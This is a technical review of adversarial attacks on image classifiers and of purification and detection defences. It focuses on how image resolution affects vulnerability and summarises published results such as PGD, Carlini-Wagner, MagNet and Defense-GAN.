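# Defending high-resolution images against adversarial attack: purification, detection and style transformation

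## What purification and detection do, and what counts as a large image

A face-identification system takes a photograph and returns the identity of the person in it. An attacker can often make it return the wrong identity by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) tests several published attacks on an identity classifier using FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The classifier was right on 94.7% of unaltered faces. The strongest attack fooled it every time, and in one demonstration it labelled a face of identity 0 as identity 2.

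One defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on adversarial examples generated during training. Two other kinds of defence, purification and detection, work on the input and leave the classifier unchanged. Purification processes the image to remove the perturbation before classification. Detection checks whether the image is adversarial, so that the system can reject it. Researchers developed many purification and detection methods on images 28 or 32 pixels on a side. A portrait 1,024 pixels on a side has 1,024 times as many pixels as a 32-pixel image.

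### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The length of the list is the input dimension, n, which equals height times width times three. The perturbation is a second list of the same length, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

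The two norms can give very different sizes for the same change. If an attacker switches one value in a portrait from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. If they instead shift all 3,145,728 values by one of the 255 brightness steps, which nobody would see, the L-infinity norm is about 0.004 and the L2 norm is about 7. Neither norm accurately measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but nearly all published results use one or the other.

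The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) includes tests on ImageNet photographs at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to four brightness steps. Much smaller changes can be enough, as when Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, give wrong labels by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

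In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as a specific person that a face should be misidentified as, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), reports that targeted attacks generally need larger perturbations and fail more often. Some pairs of classes lie closer together than others, so a result averaged over random targets can differ considerably from one for the hardest target.

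Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, but can train a substitute model, create adversarial examples against it, and send them to the real system. This can work because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another.

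An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows the type of detector but not its parameters, and one who knows everything. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets the classifier and defence together. The term "white-box" can therefore be misleading on its own. In the default setting of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker has full access to the classifier but is unaware of the detector. They treat an attacker who knows both as a different case, which is much harder to defend against.

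### How an attack finds its perturbation

Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), which moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put at the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves each value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pulls back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original:

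xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L)),

where Π stands for the pulling back, or projection. The attacker repeats this until the loss levels off, and may then restart from another random point and keep the best result. For a targeted attack the same loop runs in reverse, lowering the loss on the label the attacker wants.

PGD's reputation rests largely on one finding by Mądry and colleagues. When they restarted the attack 100,000 times on individual images, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is a reasonable conclusion from their data, but they tested only images 28 or 32 pixels wide.

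Unlike PGD, which works within a fixed perturbation budget, a minimal-distortion attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) does this by treating the classifier as linear near the image. For a linear two-class classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest step to the decision boundary is −f(x)w/‖w‖². For a real network, DeepFool computes the linear approximation, steps to its boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2%, because the steps tend to land on the boundary rather than beyond it.

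The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for an adversarial example by minimising a single objective, ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′). The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The second measures how far the target label's score falls below the highest score among the other labels. A binary search sets the constant c, which balances the two terms. The attacker can also require the target label's score to exceed the others by a margin, which requires a larger perturbation but makes the classifier assign the target label with more confidence.

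When an attack has a fixed perturbation budget, the useful measure is the share of images that withstand the attack. A minimal-distortion attack nearly always succeeds against an undefended network if the perturbation can be as large as needed, so a 100% success rate, like the one on Wang and colleagues' face images, means little unless the size of the perturbation is also reported.

### Where the defences sit and how to score them

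A purifier modifies an incoming image before passing it to the classifier, which always returns a label. Purifiers usually use a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like and can redraw the input to resemble them. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists denoising autoencoders, PixelCNN and generative adversarial networks among the earlier choices. Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing noise step by step, came later.

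A detector either passes on the original image or stops it. Some detectors inspect the image before the classifier runs. Others, including Wang and colleagues', compare the classifier's outputs on several versions of the image. Someone has to decide whether a stopped image should be checked by a person, replaced with a second photograph or refused outright. A purifier can also clean the images that the detector stops.

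Both methods are attractive for practical reasons. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that developers train a purifying model separately from both the classifier and the attack, so it can protect an existing classifier without retraining it and, in principle, defend against unanticipated attacks. Adversarial training requires retraining every classifier, with more computation than usual, and most versions protect only against the kind of attack in the training data. It may also lower accuracy on ordinary images, which Wang and colleagues think a commercial or security-sensitive operator would find hard to accept.

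The advantage isn't universal. One detector that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017 works by retraining the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained their classifiers on compressed or denoised images before testing compression and denoising as defences. Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier purification methods usually performed worse than adversarial training, especially against adaptive attacks, though they report better results for their own method.

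Evaluations commonly report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and, for detectors, the false-positive rate. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system classifies correctly with the defence switched on. Many papers call it standard accuracy, and it is worth checking that they measured it with the defence on, because a purifier that redraws every image will cause the classifier to get some clean images wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that a detector wrongly flags. It should be reported with the detection rate, which is the share of adversarial images caught, because a detector can achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging every image.

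Some papers report an attack success rate, which is easy to misread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compute it only over images that the classifier got right before the attack, so robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). If a defended system classifies 90% of clean images correctly and an attack flips 30% of those, its robust accuracy is 63%, not 70%.

### The usual test sets

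Much of the work on these defences uses images from five datasets. The side lengths below are the ones researchers commonly use, though the original files in ImageNet and CelebA-HQ can be larger.

| Test set | Content | Classes | Side (pixels) | Input dimension | Relative to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 28 | 784 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of objects and animals | 10 | 32 | 3,072 | 1 |
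| ImageNet | photographs of many kinds | 1,000 | 224 | 150,528 | 49 |
| CelebA-HQ | celebrity faces | depends on the attribute | 256 | 196,608 | 64 |
| FFHQ | portraits | depends on the task | 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 1,024 |

In this literature, "high resolution" often means the images in ImageNet or CelebA-HQ. These are much larger than CIFAR-10 images but still much smaller than phone photos, and many studies test only on images smaller than these. When Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors experimentally, their largest images were from Tiny ImageNet, at 64 pixels on a side.

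The datasets in the table differ in much more than image size. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the number of classes rises from 10 to 1,000, so an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels instead of nine. The pictures also become more varied, which makes them harder for a generative model to redraw, and researchers normally switch to a different network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the smallest L2 perturbation that fools a classifier, as a fraction of the image's L2 norm, and got about 0.2 for a small network on MNIST, 0.03 for a similar one on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. The experiment can't show that image size caused this hundredfold drop, because the classes, the variety of pictures and the network changed as well.

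An image's content can greatly affect how well detection works, even when size barely changes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images differ by only four pixels a side. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that the detector with the extra class caught 98.5% of adversarial MNIST digits when the attacker was unaware of it. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged 40% of clean images when set to catch 70% of adversarial ones. They warn against judging a defence on MNIST alone, and the same caution probably applies to any single kind of picture.

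Wang and colleagues restrict their method to one domain at a time (faces, cats or cars), because training a generative model across many domains takes more data and computing power than they had. Their 1,024-pixel portraits are much larger than any images in the usual ImageNet tests, but also much more alike, because each shows a single centred face. Success on them is evidence that the method works on large portraits, but only weak evidence that it works on large photographs in general.

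Separating the effect of an image's size from the effect of its content requires a specially designed test. Other researchers had earlier enlarged MNIST digits by repeating each pixel in a block, which raises the input dimension without adding detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank large images of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, then trained a separate classifier at each size on the same split of the same pictures. They found that attacks became easier as image size increased.

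Their design only goes up to 400 pixels, and one of the four networks, built on the image encoder CLIP, resizes every input to 224 pixels. They test adversarial training, JPEG compression and a denoiser, but not a diffusion purifier or a style-based detector.

Deployed systems now accept images much larger than these. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives a limit of 2,576 pixels on the long edge for Claude 4.7 and later models, and the service shrinks anything larger. A 3,840-by-2,160 frame is shrunk to 2,576 by 1,449 pixels, or about 11.2 million values. That is 74 times the ImageNet figure in the table and more than three times the figure for an FFHQ portrait.

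## How attacks change as images grow

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks become easier as images grow, but what counts as easier depends on how the change to the image is measured. A larger image gives the attacker more values to change, so the total change can increase while the change to each value decreases. Comparing attacks at two image sizes therefore requires a budget for the change that is equivalent at both.

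### Converting a budget between sizes

An L-infinity budget can stay the same as images grow because it limits the change to each value separately. An L2 budget limits the combined change across all values, so it must grow with the image to allow the same change per value. If an attacker changes all n values by ε, the squared changes add up to nε², so the L2 norm is ε√n.

The mean squared error (MSE) corrects for this by averaging the squared changes instead of adding them, so it equals the squared L2 norm divided by n. Its square root, the root-mean-square (RMS) change, gives the typical change to a single value. Moving every value by 8/255 produces an MSE of about 0.001 at every image size, while the L2 norm rises from 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image to 55.6 on an FFHQ portrait.

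| Side (pixels) | Input dimension | Largest L2 norm at L-infinity 8/255 | RMS change at an L2 norm of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 9.2/255 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 3.5 | 4.6/255 |
| 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 1.3/255 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 21.7 | 0.7/255 |
| 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 55.6 | 0.3/255 |

The last column shows why an L2 budget means little without an image size. A norm of 2.0 is a change of about nine brightness steps per value at 32 pixels and under a third of a step at 1,024. Scaling the budget in proportion to the image's side length keeps the change per value constant, so a budget of 2.0 at 224 pixels corresponds to 0.29 at 32 pixels and 9.1 at 1,024.

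*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) gives the general rule for an Lp norm, εₚ = ε∞ · n^(1/p). The paper justifies this by noting that resizing a natural image leaves its average squared pixel value roughly unchanged. The image's L2 norm therefore also grows with √n, and the rule preserves the ratio between the image's norm and the perturbation's. The paper offers this ratio as a rough measure of visibility, since the eye also responds differently to fine and coarse patterns.

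The conversion works between image sizes, but it doesn't make the L2 and L-infinity norms interchangeable. In a 1,024-by-1,024 image, an L2 budget of 55.6 would let an attacker turn a 32-by-32 patch from black to white, which an L-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out.

### The square-root argument

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain the effect of size through the classifier's gradient. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all n values. If no δᵢ can exceed ε in size, the attacker gets the largest sum by giving each δᵢ the sign of gᵢ, which is the FGSM step:

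L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ ≤ ε Σ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁.

To first order, then, the damage is at most the budget times the L1 norm of the gradient, so we need to know how that norm grows with n.

When a neuron is connected to all n values in an image, developers usually give it random initial weights with variance proportional to 1/n, so that its output has about the same size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is then around 1/√n. The neuron's gradient with respect to the image consists of these weights, whose absolute values add up to about n × 1/√n = √n. Random noise of size ε in each value changes the output by only about ε at any image size, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. An attacker who chooses the signs so that nothing cancels can change the output by about ε√n.

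Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds for untrained deep networks of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU activations. The number and arrangement of the layers barely matter, because the standard starting weights compensate for them. The proof doesn't cover residual connections, which many modern networks use. At the same L-infinity budget, the damage is 7 times as large for a 224-pixel image as for a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, and 32 times as large for a 1,024-pixel image.

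Equivalently, the L2 norm of the gradient doesn't depend on n, so a fixed L2 budget does the same damage at any image size. The L2 distance needed to fool the network should therefore stay constant as images grow, and the MSE should fall in proportion to 1/n, which gives a benchmark for judging measurements.

Training changes the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the pattern still holds afterwards. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels. At each size they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters, stretching the filters so that each covered a similar part of the image. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew with √n on test images, and the networks became more vulnerable, although their clean accuracy was the same at every size. Adversarial training with PGD weakened and eventually removed the dependence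 on size, but accuracy began to fall at about the point where the dependence disappeared.

Copying pixels doesn't change the information in an image. A network could in principle average each block back to one pixel and be as robust as before, so the extra vulnerability in this experiment comes from how networks learn. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a further sign of this in the gradient norms, which shrank on the training images during training until they no longer depended on image size. On test images, the norms still grew with √n, as they do in untrained networks.

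### Whether geometry makes attacks inevitable

A second line of theory concerns whether any classifier could resist attack, regardless of how networks learn. It starts from a property of high-dimensional space called concentration of measure. An image with n values can be treated as a point in an n-dimensional cube. Suppose the cube is cut in half between images whose values add up to less than n/2 and images whose values add up to more. The cube's diagonal is √n long, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 1,774 for FFHQ. Yet a point chosen at random lies only about 0.29 from the cut at either size, because its high and low values mostly average out. The same closeness holds for a set of any shape that fills half the cube.

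Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a bound on all classifiers. Take a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube, and let U be the highest value that the class's probability density reaches anywhere. A random image from that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability

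P ≥ 1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

This form includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who found a typing error in the exponent of the published theorem. They also rewrite it in terms of the MSE, γ, by putting ε² = nγ:

P ≥ 1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

If U stays fixed, the subtracted term approaches zero as n grows. With U = 1 and an MSE of 10⁻⁴, which is an RMS change of 2.6/255, the bound is 0.89 for CIFAR-10 and practically 1 at 224 pixels. The theorem is much weaker for L-infinity budgets. At 8/255, the bound is negative even with U = 1, so it doesn't constrain the probability.

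The weak point is U, which equals 1 only if every value in a class's images is random and independent, as in television static. Neighbouring pixels in real images are similar, so the images occupy a small part of the cube and U becomes enormous.

Shafahi and colleagues recognised the problem and used their enlarged MNIST digits to show that size alone needn't matter. They proved that when the side length doubles, the L2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier also doubles, so the MSE stays the same. Ordinary classifiers became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicts. CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels, although the two have almost the same input dimension. The researchers attributed this to the photographs' greater complexity.

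But blocks of copied pixels are a poor model of real high-resolution photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly images cluster within real classes. They fitted the smallest box around each class's images, with its sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n. If λ stays above zero as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially. They needed more images than dimensions, so they worked at 32 to 96 pixels and expanded each class to at least 30,000 images with flips, crops, filters and similar edits.

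In every class λ was well above zero, and it rose with image size. The average for the food photographs went from 0.82 at 32 pixels to 2.27 at 96, which means the geometric mean of the box's sides shrank from 0.44 to 0.10, in a cube whose sides are 1.

A class confined to such a small box must have a density of at least e^(λn), which outweighs the e^(−πnγ) in the bound. The bound is therefore informative only when γ exceeds roughly λ/π. For the food photographs at 32 pixels, this threshold is an MSE of 0.26, an average change of half the full brightness range. Real attacks need an MSE between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The classes probably look more compact than they are because the dataset includes 60 edited copies of each original food photograph, but no plausible correction would lower the threshold to the MSE of real attacks.

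So the theorem doesn't show that attacks on real photographs are inevitable, but that doesn't mean a robust classifier exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a result by Pal, Sulam and Vidal that robustness requires classes to be both compact and far enough apart. They consider the second condition practically impossible to check for real images, so experiments remain the main evidence.

### Measuring the same pictures at four sizes

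The June 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues is the most direct test of size so far. It uses three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of seeds from 15 vegetables.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the classifier has to name which of 10 generators made each one.

MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet50 and the CLIP classifier were each trained at each of the four sizes in four ways: with no defence, with JPEG compression, with a denoiser and with adversarial training. This gave 64 models per dataset and 192 in total.

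They attacked each model with a version of PGD that has no effective limit on perturbation size. It increases the loss for up to 5,000 steps and stops as soon as the label changes, which gives an estimate of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. Their main measure is the MSE needed to fool the model on 90% of the images it originally classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust model at each image size.

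| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 times |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 times |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 times |

The Food-30 row shows the effect of image size most clearly, because the same model, an adversarially trained ResNet50, is the most robust at every size. The ResynthDB row compares an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels with a CLIP model using JPEG at 400. The fall there can be much steeper for a single model. The MobileNet's figure drops to 2.08 × 10⁻⁷ at 400 pixels, about 340 times lower than at 64.

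The RMS and L2 figures below are calculated from the published Food-30 results to match the units of the earlier table. At 64 pixels, an MSE of 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ is an RMS change of 4.5/255. At 400 pixels the RMS change is 1.9/255, so the attacker needs less than half as much change per value. But the larger image has 39 times as many values, so the total L2 norm rises from about 2.0 to 5.2. Measured by L2 norm alone, the larger images would appear harder to attack.

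If the L2 norm had stayed constant, as the square-root argument predicts for untrained networks, the MSE would have fallen by a factor of 39. It fell by a factor of 5.6, so the direction agrees with the theory but the effect is much weaker. The other Food-30 models show the same pattern. In all 16 combinations of network and defence, the MSE fell at every increase in image size, by a total factor of 5 to 28.

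On ResynthDB, by contrast, seven of the 16 combinations showed a more than 39-fold drop, so even the total L2 norm decreased. For an undefended ResNet50, the drop was 132-fold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that image size matters more when the classifier relies on weak cues, and the traces that distinguish one image generator from another are probably fainter than the differences between pizza and macarons. The classification task may therefore matter as much as the pixel count when defending a large-image system.

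Two details of the design could exaggerate the trend. The convolutional networks use filters of fixed size, so a filter covers a smaller part of the picture at 400 pixels than at 64. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues stretched their filters to prevent this. The adversarial training also used the same settings at every image size, with at most 200 steps of size 0.01. PGD for the L2 norm usually takes steps of fixed L2 length. If it did here, no training perturbation could exceed an L2 norm of 2.0, which is 4.6/255 per value at 64 pixels but only 0.7/255 at 400. The models for larger images would then have trained against a weaker attack, and a budget scaled to image size might have worked better. Weaker training can't explain the whole trend, because an undefended ResNet50 on Food-30 also fell, by about 8 times.

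Targeted attacks follow a similar pattern. Averaged over target classes, forcing a chosen label on Food-30 took 3.6 times the MSE of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. For the hardest target, the ratio fell from 5.5 to 4.4. On VegSeed, the average ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3. On ResynthDB, it fell to 2.3 at 128 pixels and rose again to 3.9 at 400, where the perturbations are so small that the ratio becomes unreliable.

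Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the relative extra distance needed to choose the label should shrink toward zero as n grows. In their proof, the extra L2 distance depends on how much of the cube the target class occupies, not on n. It is about 1 with 30 classes of equal volume and about 1.5 with 1,000. However, the theorem assumes a bounded density, and their own measurements show that real images violate this condition. The Food-30 and VegSeed results therefore support the claim better than the proof does.

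### What the preprocessing results can and can't tell us

JPEG compression and denoising are simple purifiers, so their results matter for the methods in later sections. At 400 pixels on Food-30, an undefended ResNet50 was fooled at an MSE of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶. Denoising raised this to 2.63 × 10⁻⁶, about 1.5 times higher, but JPEG compression lowered it to 1.21 × 10⁻⁶, which is worse than no defence. Adversarial training raised it to 5.68 × 10⁻⁵, 33 times the undefended figure, so it is the baseline a purifier has to beat.

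All of these changes are tiny. The undefended figure is an RMS change of a third of a brightness step, but ordinary 8-bit image files store only whole steps. To match that MSE in such a file, an attacker would have to change about one value in nine by a full step. At this scale, saving the attacked image to a file can affect the attack's success as much as the defence does.

A larger problem with the JPEG and denoising results is that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe preprocessing each test image before classification but don't say whether PGD computed its gradients through that step or checked success on the whole system. If it attacked only the classifier, the figures describe networks trained on compressed or denoised images and are little evidence about compression or denoising as a defence. If it attacked the whole system, it needed an approximation for JPEG's rounding step,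 which has no useful gradient, and a poor approximation would make the defence look stronger than it is.

The ranking also depends on the network. Denoising raised the CLIP model's figure on Food-30 at 400 pixels from 6.12 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵, well above the 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ it reached with adversarial training. On ResynthDB at 400 pixels, the CLIP model with JPEG was the most robust of all 16.

Fooling the undefended CLIP model on Food-30 took 6.5 times less MSE with 400-pixel images than with 64-pixel ones. A larger network input can't be the cause, because CLIP's encoder always receives a 224-pixel image, whatever the size of the original. The more likely explanations are that larger originals keep more fine detail and that the attacker controls more values before the resizing. A system that accepts large uploads and shrinks them internally may therefore be easier to attack than one that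 accepts only small images.

### When larger images help

Larger images also contain more information about their subject, which should help a classifier. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that choosing the best test resolution significantly raised accuracy in most cases on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two collections of naturally difficult photographs. The photographs contain no adversarial perturbations, so this is evidence about clean accuracy.

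In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained eight networks on 224-pixel images at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, then tested them under attack at sizes from 192 to 384 pixels without further training. All eight had their highest robust accuracy at 256 or 288 pixels, 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points above their robust accuracy at 224. Singh and colleagues called this surprising because a fixed L-infinity budget gives the attacker more power at a larger size.

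Their most detailed results are for one large convolutional network, which they tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The attack success rates in the table are calculated from their accuracies using the formula given earlier.

| Test size (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Attack success at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Attack success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
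| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 28.5% | 29.5% | 60.2% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 26.1% | 30.4% | 59.9% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 25.5% | 31.0% | 59.7% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 26.4% | 29.8% | 61.6% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 63.9% |

At 256 pixels the network improved on both measures. At 288 pixels and a budget of 4/255, it classified more attacked images correctly than at 224, but only because it classified more clean images correctly to begin with. The attack succeeded slightly more often on those images. At 8/255 the extra clean accuracy no longer made up for the stronger attack, and robust accuracy at 288 and 320 pixels fell below its level at 224. Singh and colleagues also found only marginal gains for L2 attacks when they scaled the budget with the side length.

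This explains much of the difference between Singh and colleagues' results and those of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. Classifying more clean images correctly can raise a network's robust accuracy. The MSE at 90% success leaves out every image that the network got wrong before the attack, and it depends on the images that are hardest to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that their larger-image models can be more accurate under very small perturbations because of their better clean accuracy, but lose that lead as the perturbation grows. The range of sizes also differs. Singh and colleagues' best results come from increasing the side by 14% to 29%, while the other study increases it by 525%.

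The strongest evidence that extra resolution can help comes from networks trained separately at each image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 pixels, shrank them to smaller sizes, and repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment. Vulnerability still depended on size in much the same way. But adversarially trained networks had a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the original photographs than on the shrunken ones. Unlike the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, these photographs contained real detail that was lost when they were shrunk, and this loss did more harm than the smaller size did good.

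Larger images add more useful detail for some tasks than for others. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) compares ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels. Their intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the images vary, stayed the same while the input dimension grew 25-fold. A classifier was about 99% accurate on this two-class task at each size, so extra pixels could do little to improve it. A system that has to tell apart thousands of faces may benefit more from the extra pixels, though they also give an attacker more values to change.

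Some detectors may also work better on larger images. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) reports that, as resolution increases, a simple threshold on the classifier's raw scores catches more of the attacks that push those scores unusually high.

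## Purifying an image by reconstructing it with a generative model

JPEG compression and ordinary denoising process every image in much the same way, regardless of its content. A purifier built on a generative model instead replaces the input with a similar image that the model could plausibly have produced.

Reconstruction works if the perturbation has pushed the input away from ordinary images and the nearest ordinary image still shows the same thing. The difficulty is in keeping the replacement close enough to the input to preserve the details the classifier needs, without also copying the perturbation. MagNet, Defense-GAN and DiffPure each handle this differently.

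### MagNet: passing the image through an autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an image into an internal code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained autoencoders on clean images only, to make the output match the input. They then processed each incoming image x in three steps:

1. A detector measures the reconstruction error, which is the distance between x and the autoencoder's output. It rejects the image if the error is above a threshold.
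2. A second autoencoder, called the reformer, reconstructs any image that passes.
3. The classifier labels the reconstruction.

Meng and Chen's defense uses a detector to catch large perturbations, which an autoencoder trained on clean images reproduces badly, and a reformer to handle small ones. On CIFAR-10, they added two detectors that compare the classifier's outputs for the original and reconstructed images.

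The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to 0%. MagNet raised it to 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10, with rejected adversarial images counted as successes. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the defence. When Meng and Chen removed the detectors and ran the attack through the reformer as well, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0%.

MagNet trains eight autoencoders and picks one at random for each test. Accuracy stayed above 90% when an attack targeted one autoencoder and MagNet used a different one. With random selection it was about 81%, roughly what would be expected if the attacker guessed the right autoencoder one time in eight. The experiment didn't try a perturbation designed to fool all eight, which a determined attacker would look for. Later in 2017, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*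 rejected the claim that MagNet is robust.

### Defense-GAN: searching for the closest generated image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator G, which turns a latent code z into an image. The latent code is a short list of numbers, and during training a second network tries to tell the generated images from real ones. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean images and used it to purify an input x by solving

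z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖².

The search starts from R random latent codes and takes L gradient steps from each to make the generated image more like x. The classifier then receives G(z*), the closest match found. Because the generator produces this image, a perturbation can remain only if the generator can reproduce it.

The number of search steps controls how closely the output follows the input. Samangouei and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 10 restarts and a black-box FGSM attack at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. With 25 steps, accuracy was 92.7% on clean digits and 79.6% on attacked ones. With 400 steps, these figures rose to 98.7% and 93.3%. At 1,600 steps, clean accuracy reached 99.6%, but accuracy under attack fell to 90.8% because the search had begun to reproduce the perturbation. Restarts mattered even more, since a single search often gets stuck on a poor match. With 100 steps,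 going from one restart to 20 raised clean accuracy from 70.4% to 99.7%.

Samangouei and colleagues argued that white-box attacks would struggle because the attacker has to compute gradients back through the whole search. But at the same budget, one MNIST classifier kept 98.8% accuracy against white-box FGSM and only 91% to 93% against black-box FGSM. A white-box attacker could always run the black-box attack, so the white-box attack was probably following poor gradients, which makes the 98.8% figure weak evidence of robustness.

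### Why photographs are harder to reconstruct than digits

Handwritten digits differ in a few ways, such as slant, stroke width and the shape of a loop, and a short latent code can record most of them. Photographs vary in many more ways, including their objects, backgrounds, lighting, viewpoint and texture. If the latent code has k numbers, the generator can only produce images on a surface of at most k dimensions inside the n-dimensional space of possible images. The reconstruction loses anything in the input that lies off this surface, including real detail. A longer code preserves more detail, but it can also preserve more of the perturbation.

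In theory, the reconstruction error on clean images approaches zero if the generator has enough capacity and training succeeds. Samangouei and colleagues warn that GANs are hard to train and that a poor one lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Nie and colleagues point to mode collapse, in which a GAN learns to produce only some of the kinds of image in its training set. The search then can't find a good match for an input of a missing kind.

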